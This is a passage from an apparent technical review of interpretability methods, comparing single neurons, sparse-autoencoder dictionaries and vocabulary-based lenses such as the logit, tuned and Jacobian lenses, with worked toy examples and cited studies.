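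Arora and colleagues also traced questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require a model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. On that question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. They picked out by hand 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For five of the six groups, pushing the group up or down changed the model's top answer. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions they tried.

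These interventions show that some neurons do what their labels suggest, but much less about the other 234, which nobody sorted into groups. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and think researchers need better ways to cluster and describe them.

Learned dictionaries provide some support for neurons. A transcoder is a dictionary trained to imitate an MLP, so each of its features has one vector for reading the stream and another for writing to it. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many of these features are copies of a single neuron, with matching vectors and activations. The rest of the transcoder varies between training seeds, but it still represents many interpretable concepts that no single neuron does, so neurons don't make the dictionary redundant.

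*Scaling Monosemanticity* reached nearly the opposite result. It compared a random set of features from a dictionary of about a million with the best-correlated neuron for each in all the earlier layers, and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The two findings are compatible because that dictionary described the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers, while a transcoder imitates one MLP, whose neurons are the obvious things for its features to copy. The samples also differed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* picked neurons at random, whereas *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked at the strongest neuron activations and found them about as interpretable as those of transcoder features.

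### One job or several

Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons are interpretable is the most widely quoted, but it is also the least precise. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A neuron can count as having "one main job" even if it also has smaller, related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general or to steam engines. A stricter judge could say that each neuron has several jobs. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the definition of "one thing" and on how far down one looks into the weak activations,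 and says the essay includes a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Cammarata cares more about why several features end up on the same neuron. If a network packs unrelated features together to save space, knowing one of a neuron's functions doesn't help predict the others. But a neuron's label is a fair guide to whatever the labeller missed if the neuron builds new functions on its first one, as in the "iy" example. For grounding, this difference matters more than the exact percentage. So far, the evidence that neurons grow this way is a collection of examples Cammarata has followed through training, rather than a count of how many neurons do so.

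Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, looked for separate jobs more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When a neuron activated strongly, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and how later parts of the network used its output. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects. The exceptions had only a few modes, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

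Any clustering method will produce clusters, so Tigges and colleagues included a set of random directions as a control. This addresses Szegedy's objection. If random mixtures of neurons had equally tidy modes, the tidiness would come from the method and would be no reason to prefer neurons.

Shone and Dunlap avoid most of the argument over inputs by looking at what a neuron adds. They read each output vector with the J-lens, a tool that shows which tokens a direction makes more likely, and tested their readings by switching neurons off. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron responds to both the password cracker and the Gospel author, but it adds the same concept in both contexts. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its output vector, and that reverse vector promotes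 "John".

This figure is consistent with the low scores of 2023 because the two measure different things. Raters in 2023 had to explain what a neuron responds to, and the John neuron would still have puzzled them. Output labels alone are enough for working out what a model is about to say, but detecting a particular kind of text also requires knowing which inputs the neurons respond to.

Another old objection was that a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still interpret how the model recalls it. Removing the fact is harder, since changing one or two of the neurons often leaves the answer intact.

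In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and their effects on the output. The method needs no training data, and the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search, though they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

There is also a theoretical argument against superposition among neurons. Linsefors expects that if features overlapped in both the stream and the MLPs, the interference would add up to too much noise. Linsefors also cites a result from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that as few as possible matter on any one input. The method could have found more pieces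 than neurons, as superposition would suggest, but it found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLPs.

That is evidence against heavy superposition in one very small model. It doesn't show that each piece is a neuron, because having fewer pieces than neurons could equally mean that several neurons perform one computation together. Bushnaq and colleagues, including Linsefors, write that neurons "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations".

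### The weak activations

Most of the evidence that neurons are interpretable concerns their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues place the interpretable range above a neuron's 97th percentile and below its 3rd, which covers about 6% of its values. The remaining values are rarely exactly zero, so describing a state only by its strong activations leaves out many small contributions.

Tigges and colleagues tested how much the small contributions matter by deleting them. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. The researchers kept the 320 strongest for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

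The 8% figure understates how many neurons the model uses because it excludes the shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

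The 2.9% rise is also an average, so it might reflect a slight worsening on all text or a complete failure on a few rare kinds. People who monitor models tend to care about the rare kinds.

The main contribution from inneratom-ai is a comparison of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many on each token. The number needed also rises with model size in the other families, though by widely varying amounts.

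| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Cammarata's claim is about what each neuron does. Every neuron could be perfectly clear and a model could still need 286,000 of them for one token, which is too many for anyone to read. Circuits for a single behaviour are far smaller, like the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because they only have to explain one difference between two scores. Grounding in neurons therefore looks practical for specific questions, but much less so for a full account of a state.

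inneratom-ai raises a separate doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective, in that the strongest activations land on few distinct tokens, but only when one measures them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the tidiness there may be the router's doing. The study hasn't run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

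### Descriptions and the texts behind them

A description of a neuron is only useful if it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, then judged whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Models also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

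The 95% is the least impressive of these results, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, and even a vague description like "American places" might be enough. The 73% means more because it requires the right strength at the right token, and the repair shows up in the model's own predictions. Writing new text is a good way to test whether a description is too narrow, because the new text doesn't reuse the examples that suggested the description.

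All of this depends on which texts the researchers collected. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour they haven't seen, so it isn't enough for labels to work on familiar text. The post says researchers should try other kinds of text, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

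Shone and Dunlap list this worry among the original reasons for moving away from neurons, citing Bolukbasi's 2021 finding that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. Newer evidence comes from *RACE* (2026), which ranked neurons by importance in three task domains and took the top 1% in each. Only about 8.5% of the selected MLP neurons were common to all three domains, compared with about 26% of the selected units in the attention layers.

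Low overlap is expected if neurons have specific functions, so it isn't an argument against them. But someone who labels a model using texts from one domain will learn little about the neurons that matter most in another. Output labels depend less on the choice of texts, because a neuron's output vector is fixed in the weights. They still depend on it somewhat, because the J-lens averages over a set of texts to translate that vector into tokens. For input labels, the only real solution is to run the tests on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists.

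### Neurons that recur in other models

Neurons need no fitting, so a second analysis of the same model can't produce different axes, though a second training run can. We have no reason to expect neuron 300 in one run to resemble neuron 300 in another, but the other model might have a matching neuron elsewhere, and we could then apply the same label to it.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for twins in models trained from five different seeds. They gave matching every advantage by using the same architecture and the same training data, so that the result would be a rough upper limit for models that differ more. They ran each model on 100 million tokens and compared each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other four. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by luck, so they repeated the search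 after scrambling each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which acts roughly as a rotation. The score is

excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a scrambled one

averaged over the four other models. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75, against 0.2 after scrambling, has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis.

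Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium passed the test, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, and higher in GPT2-small, at 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. That conclusion is too strong, because a neuron can have a clear function in one model even if another model splits that function among three neurons. Whatever the cause, the small share suggests that few labels would transfer from one model to another.

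The neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret. Many respond to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 English letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others track the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic. Many of the recurring neurons have near-duplicates in their own model, so a good match may not be the only one.

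Later work supports the link between clarity and recurrence. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored neurons for how cleanly they represent one thing and measured each neuron's best correlation with any neuron in another model. Cleaner neurons had better matches in all twelve comparisons between image models. The pattern also held among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, but it was weaker, and the test used only single common words, so it didn't measure how neurons respond to context.

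Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The final share depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 11.33% at 0.4 but 2.41% at 0.6. GPT2-small also had an unusually high share in the earlier study, so 5% is probably a poor guess for other models.

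Nandan and colleagues report that switching off all the universal neurons badly disrupted the model's predictions, while switching off the rest, about 94% of the MLP neurons, had little effect. If it held up, this result would suggest that the few universal neurons are the ones that matter. But it is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that even the smallest Gemma 3 needs 37.9% of its neurons on every token. The damage from removing universal neurons was also concentrated in the first layer. It would be rash to assume that these neurons are the ones that matter until someone repeats the experiment in a larger model.

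The general layout of neuron roles recurs across models more reliably than individual neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others that lower them. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise scores become more common from about halfway through the layers, but those that lower scores outnumber them near the very end. Five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. A developer studying a new model can therefore guess where to look for a neuron that suppresses years, but not which neuron it will be.

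These seed studies all used small, older models without gated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the share of universal neurons falls as models grow, but they couldn't test this without larger models trained from several seeds. Present evidence suggests that a developer with a newly trained model already has its axes but can reuse very few of the old labels. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, more than 400,000 neurons would need new descriptions. AI agents can now write these, but someone still has to check them on the texts that the new model will process.

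## The case for a learned dictionary of features

Describing 400,000 neurons is worthwhile only if neurons are the right units to describe. The rival view is that a model's real units are directions spread over many neurons, and that a neuron looks confusing because it takes part in many of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study in which neurons scored poorly, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If each of these is a feature with its own combination of neurons, studying that one neuron won't separate them. The architecture doesn't mark the combinations, so researchers have to find them by fitting them to the model's activity.

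### Small networks that use superposition

Much of the support for this view comes from the toy-model experiments that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. They made up the data, so they knew what the features were. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

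h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

When the network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores and how it arranges them depend on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and doesn't store the rest. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

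Three features in two dimensions show why. Place them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, the state is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, which ReLU removes, so the network recovers the input exactly, even with no offsets. If features 1 and 2 are both 1, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes back at half its value. If all three are 1, the directions cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

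Superposition works better than separate axes when features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability 5%, independently, and otherwise 0. Two or more are then active on only 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Giving two features their own axes and always guessing the average for the third produces an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as large. If each feature is active half the time, superposition is worse, with an error of 0.56 for the triangle and 0.25 for the separate axes.

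Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

fraction for feature i = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For the triangle, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) connects these shapes to trained toy networks' use of nearly all their available dimensions. The features then settle into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace.

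Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes were probably, at least in part, a quirk of the toy model. Their experiments with correlated features are more relevant to real text. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, and features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. When there wasn't enough room, two features that always occurred together merged into a single direction, so no method could recover them separately from the network's states.

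In a further experiment, networks computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature, and when they were very sparse, every neuron responded to several. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on several others. Such a neuron appears to represent a single feature in its strongest activations but a mixture in its weak ones. Evidence like that of Tigges and colleagues, which covers roughly the most extreme 6% of a neuron's activations, therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

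### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition without knowing the features in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the standard version. For a state x and a dictionary of F entries, the encoder computes an amount for each entry, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions in those amounts:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_F v_F

The vector eᵢ reads entry i from the state, vᵢ is the entry's direction in the dictionary, and cᵢ and b are learned offsets. The list of amounts f is the sparse code. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many states,

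|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|v₁| + f₂|v₂| + … + f_F|v_F|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once, and λ sets its strength. The penalty multiplies each amount by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions, without becoming any sparser.

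The L1 penalty also makes the amounts too small. Suppose a state is exactly one unit along a direction of length 1, and λ is 0.2. The correct amount, 1, gives a loss of 0.2, but 0.9 gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training settles on 0.9. Replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, avoids this. Some entries also stop activating altogether. Shi and colleagues report that this can happen to up to 90% of a large dictionary, though an extra loss term and a better starting point kept the figure to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4.

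The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries and described the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance. This is far fewer than the 286,000 neurons needed per token for the largest Gemma 3, but the difference overstates how much more readable the dictionary is, because the dictionary covers only one site in the model and leaves up to 35% of the variance there unexplained.

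The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general, and classical approximations search step by step. Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might be "too strong" and find features that the model can't extract. An encoder that resembles an MLP layer should be able to extract about the same features as the model. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that an encoder this simple can miss the right code even when the dictionary is correct.

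Training produces numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model proposes a description. To test the descriptions of a few features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description for about 1,000 activations of each feature. The strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and landmarks. Researchers can also change how strongly a feature is active and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. It is harder to measure whether a feature activates *every* time its concept appears, which matters most for monitoring.

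Good scores don't prove that training found the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues describe a control dictionary whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet it scored close to a fully trained dictionary on several common evaluations. Tests that edit a couple of entries to produce a specific change in behaviour were better at distinguishing trained dictionaries from random ones.

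### When the data determine the dictionary

If very different dictionaries fit the same states equally well, we can't tell from the fit which one the model uses. Sparse coding, the branch of signal processing that deals with this problem, has theorems about when the dictionary is unique. In these theorems, dictionaries that differ only in the order and scale of their directions count as the same, much as we have to ignore the order and scale of a layer's neurons.

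*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) considers data in which each observation is a sum of at most k of m fixed directions, plus a limited amount of noise. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the directions are unique up to an error proportional to the noise.

- Two different codes with at most k non-zero entries never produce the same state. The triangle passes for k = 1 but fails for k = 2 if amounts can be negative, because w₁ + w₂ is the same state as −w₃.
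- The directions occur in varied enough combinations. If "thunder" and "lightning" were always active together, no amount of data would show that they were two features.
- There are enough observations of each combination. A suitable set of m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m is sufficient, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m.

With 10 directions and 2 active at a time, the formula gives 460 observations. The theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), which assumes no noise, used 4,050. For 4,096 directions with 40 active, a typical size for a small language model, the newer formula gives more than 10¹⁰⁰. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and in small simulations a fraction of that number was usually enough. Garfinkle and Hillar also show that almost every dictionary meets the first condition if the space has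 at least 2k dimensions, so uniqueness isn't unusual, at least for data that really are sparse sums.

If the first condition is only narrowly met, small errors can cause large changes in the code, so most guarantees require low overlap between directions. If any two unit directions have a dot product of at most μ, and up to k features are active with values no larger than 1, the interference in a dot-product reading can reach kμ. With 40 active features and overlaps of 0.05, the worst case is 2, twice the largest possible signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers high overlap probably unavoidable in large language models because their features are correlated. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness without assuming a known number of features, but the proof still requires low overlap and a limit on how many features are active.

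Nobody can check these conditions on a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. A fitted dictionary that met every condition would be the only one possible, up to the noise, but the first condition is NP-hard to check in general. The stronger condition that Nelson and colleagues discuss, restricted isometry, requires every small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular, and the example above has about 10⁹⁶ groups of 40. They propose checking only the combinations that the encoder produces, which is feasible. Their theorem gives a nearly unique dictionary if those combinations are varied and the reconstruction error is small. Some of the Claude dictionaries miss a third of the variance, and with an error that large, such a guarantee may be very weak.

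Nelson and colleagues also prove that knowing the right dictionary doesn't always determine the code. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the states equally well from the same directions and still disagree about which entries are active. Because they can't test whether a dictionary recovers the true features without knowing those features, they test whether repeated fits agree. This is a weaker requirement, but real dictionaries often fail it.

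### Larger dictionaries split features

Researchers are free to choose the number of entries in the dictionary, and changing it changes the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Such splitting may represent the same content in finer detail, but it can also remove the general feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that has entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

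A related failure, absorption, is harder to notice. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on the word "short". This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the state contains one unit of each. Using a separate entry for each direction gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them reconstructs the state just as perfectly with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Under a top-k rule, using the single entry also frees one of the k places. Training therefore tends to produce the combined entry, which activates on "short" in place of the general one.

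Anyone monitoring with the general feature would find its label correct whenever it activates, but would have no sign of the cases where it should activate and doesn't. The same arithmetic applies to properties that vary independently, so a dictionary may learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether the entries are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary directions. Many entries turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, which resembled the entries of smaller dictionaries. Making a dictionary larger therefore doesn't simply bring it closer to a final list of indivisible entries.

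Better training reduces some of this. Shi and colleagues describe Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few entries have to rebuild the state by themselves, then a larger group including them, and so on. Later, more specialised entries therefore can't make up for gaps in the general features of the first group. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

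Reconstruction error causes a different distortion because it weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of whether the model uses that direction. In one case that Shi and colleagues discuss, a standard autoencoder placed 593 dictionary entries around a direction that hardly affected the output, while an autoencoder that also had to preserve the model's output and later activations placed only two there.

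### Features that don't fit the format

A dictionary entry is one direction with one amount, and some features may not have that form. The usual example is the months arranged in a circle. If each month has one entry and only one entry is active at a time, a point midway between two months is 15 degrees from the nearest direction, an error of about 26% of its length. With 24 entries the error falls to about 13%, and more entries can make it as small as desired, but a person reading the dictionary would see separate features rather than one circle. Shi and colleagues give another example, a model that represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, which a dictionary also splits into pieces. They report that changing the circular part of a model's state changed its answers in two calendar tasks, which shows that the model uses that part. As noted earlier, though,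 ordinary one-direction features can also form a circle when a network compresses them.

Bushnaq argues that even if every feature had a single direction and could be read with a dot product, it wouldn't follow that the model's state is the sum of its features. A model could have a thousand animal features in a space of only fifty dimensions, where the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" would then be a particular mixture of attributes. Both kinds of feature would matter to the computation. Some circuits would read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others would read furriness to work out who might have an allergic reaction.

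The state (3, 4) from the earlier example can serve as a small example here. Let the two axes mean "large" and "furry", and let the direction (0.6, 0.8) mean "bear". Circuits reading these three directions get 3, 4 and 5. The "large" and "furry" features in those amounts add up to the whole state, and so does the "bear" feature alone. Adding all three therefore gives (6, 8), twice the real state. Halving every amount corrects the sum, but then none of the amounts matches what a circuit reads.

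So a dictionary has to pick one description, and either choice makes some simple computation look complicated. If it uses the thousand animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections, one for each animal. If it uses the fifty attributes, a circuit for elephant facts appears to have fifty connections.

Critics answer that in this example the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just a common combination of them, like "red triangle". To have a proper concept of an elephant, they say, a model would need an elephant direction that stays the same when the elephant is tiny, pink or furry. Bushnaq responds that circuits reading the elephant direction exist either way, and an account that leaves them out misses part of how the model works. That seems right, but the example is invented, and how often real models work like this is an empirical question. Bushnaq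 would rather split the weights into simple computations first and then see which directions they read and write. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tries this on the toy model of superposition, where the right answer is known to be one piece per column of W. According to Shi and colleagues, demonstrations of this approach on language models are still smaller than those of dictionaries.

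### What a dictionary can do without being unique

The best reply to these objections is that a decomposition can be useful without being the only correct one. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether features are fundamental to a model or just a convenient description. They wanted to explain when a feature is active and what changing it does, and to account for a substantial part of what the layer does. Several dictionaries of different sizes could meet all three goals. An engineer who wants to detect vulnerable code can choose whichever dictionary has a reliable feature for it, and the split base64 features still accurately describe the text they activate on.

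A learned dictionary works for finding something one is looking for, but much less well for claims about a whole model. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list all of a model's features and so rule out dangerous behaviour. That requires a complete list, so the dictionary can't miss a third of the variance or let one feature be silently absorbed into another. Claims about mechanisms are also affected, because two fits of a dictionary can lead to incompatible accounts of the same mechanism, and both can't be correct. Nelson and colleagues therefore call repeatability a "bare minimum" for such claims.

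### One model, one site

Even a unique and complete dictionary would describe only the site where it was fitted, because its encoder and decoder consist of vectors in that site's coordinates. The quarter turn that broke the French-text detector therefore breaks a dictionary entry too. For example, an entry whose encoder subtracts 2 from the first coordinate and applies ReLU outputs 1 for the state (3, 4). In the rotated copy that state is (−4, 3), so the subtraction gives −6 and ReLU outputs 0.

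The repair for an exact rotation is also the same. It rotates every reading vector, every dictionary direction and the decoder's offset b, leaves the encoder's offsets unchanged, and keeps the labels. But another layer of the same model isn't a rotated copy of the original layer. Its states have a different average and typical size, which the offsets depend on, and it may hold features that the model hadn't yet computed at the original layer. Fitting a correction between layers or models may still save some work, but how much depends on what they have in common.

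Developers have mostly fitted a new dictionary for each site. Gemma Scope, a public collection that Shi and colleagues describe, has more than 400 dictionaries, covering three sites in every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

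## The case for the vocabulary as the reference

Gemma Scope's dictionaries contain directions that mean nothing to a reader until someone has studied the texts that activate them. A token such as "spider" already has a meaning readers know, and it is the same whichever model produces the token. Every language model ends its computation by turning its internal state into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Adding the unembedding's row for "spider" to the final state raises the score for "spider", so that row is a direction with a known meaning.

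But this only works at the last layer. To use the vocabulary as a reference for earlier layers, researchers need a lens, which maps an intermediate state to scores over the vocabulary.

### Three ways to read a middle layer

The three main lenses all finish with the model's own last steps, normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding U. They differ in what they do to the state r first:

logit lens: scores = U · norm(r)

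tuned lens: scores = U · norm(Ar + b)

J-lens: scores = U · norm(Jr)

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the state unchanged and shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies it to a 34-layer Gemma 3 model that has just read "the animal that spins webs has". At first the top tokens are generic continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

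The logit lens needs no fitting, but it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer of a frozen model, they trained a matrix A and an offset b that translate the layer's states before the unembedding is applied. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

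However, a translator trained to predict the model's output can miss what a state represents. If a state at layer 20 represents "spider", and "spider" in this context usually leads to "eight", the best-trained translator will output "eight". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead like this when a model passes through an unspoken intermediate step, and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens for studying such steps.

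### The Jacobian lens

The same paper, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens). This lens replaces the trained translator with a measurement of what the later layers do.

Suppose we nudge one coordinate of the state at layer 20 by a tiny amount and record how far each coordinate of the final state moves per unit of nudge. This gives one column of numbers. Repeating it for every coordinate gives a square matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. A nudge at position t can also affect the final state at any later position t′, because attention moves information forward, so there is a Jacobian for every such pair of positions. The J-lens uses their average:

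J = average of ∂r_final(t′) / ∂r(t)

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. Each layer gets one matrix.

A two-dimensional example, ignoring normalisation, shows how J corrects for a change of coordinates. Suppose the later layers only apply the quarter turn from earlier, (x, y) to (−y, x), and the unembedding row for "spider" is (0, 1). A middle layer then has to write "spider" along (1, 0) so that the later layers turn it to (0, 1). If the state is (3, 0), the logit lens computes a score of 0 for "spider". J is the quarter turn here, so the J-lens first moves the state to (0, 3) and then computes a score of 3.

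Multiplying U by J in advance gives the same answer. The row for "spider" becomes (1, 0), which is the direction the middle layer uses. The rows of UJ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token at each layer.

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose that pushing a state along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt. In the one prompt in a hundred that asks about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 4. The average effect is 1 on "spider" and 0.04 on "eight", so we read the direction as "spider". If we used the Jacobian from the legs prompt alone, we would read it as "eight".

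On the Gemma prompt about webs, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" rank higher. The Anthropic researchers give a longer chain from Claude Opus 4.5, which had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

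### The J-space

A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. The J-lens vectors are therefore heavily overcomplete, which means that many different combinations of them produce the same state. Reading a state's coordinates requires a further rule for choosing one combination.

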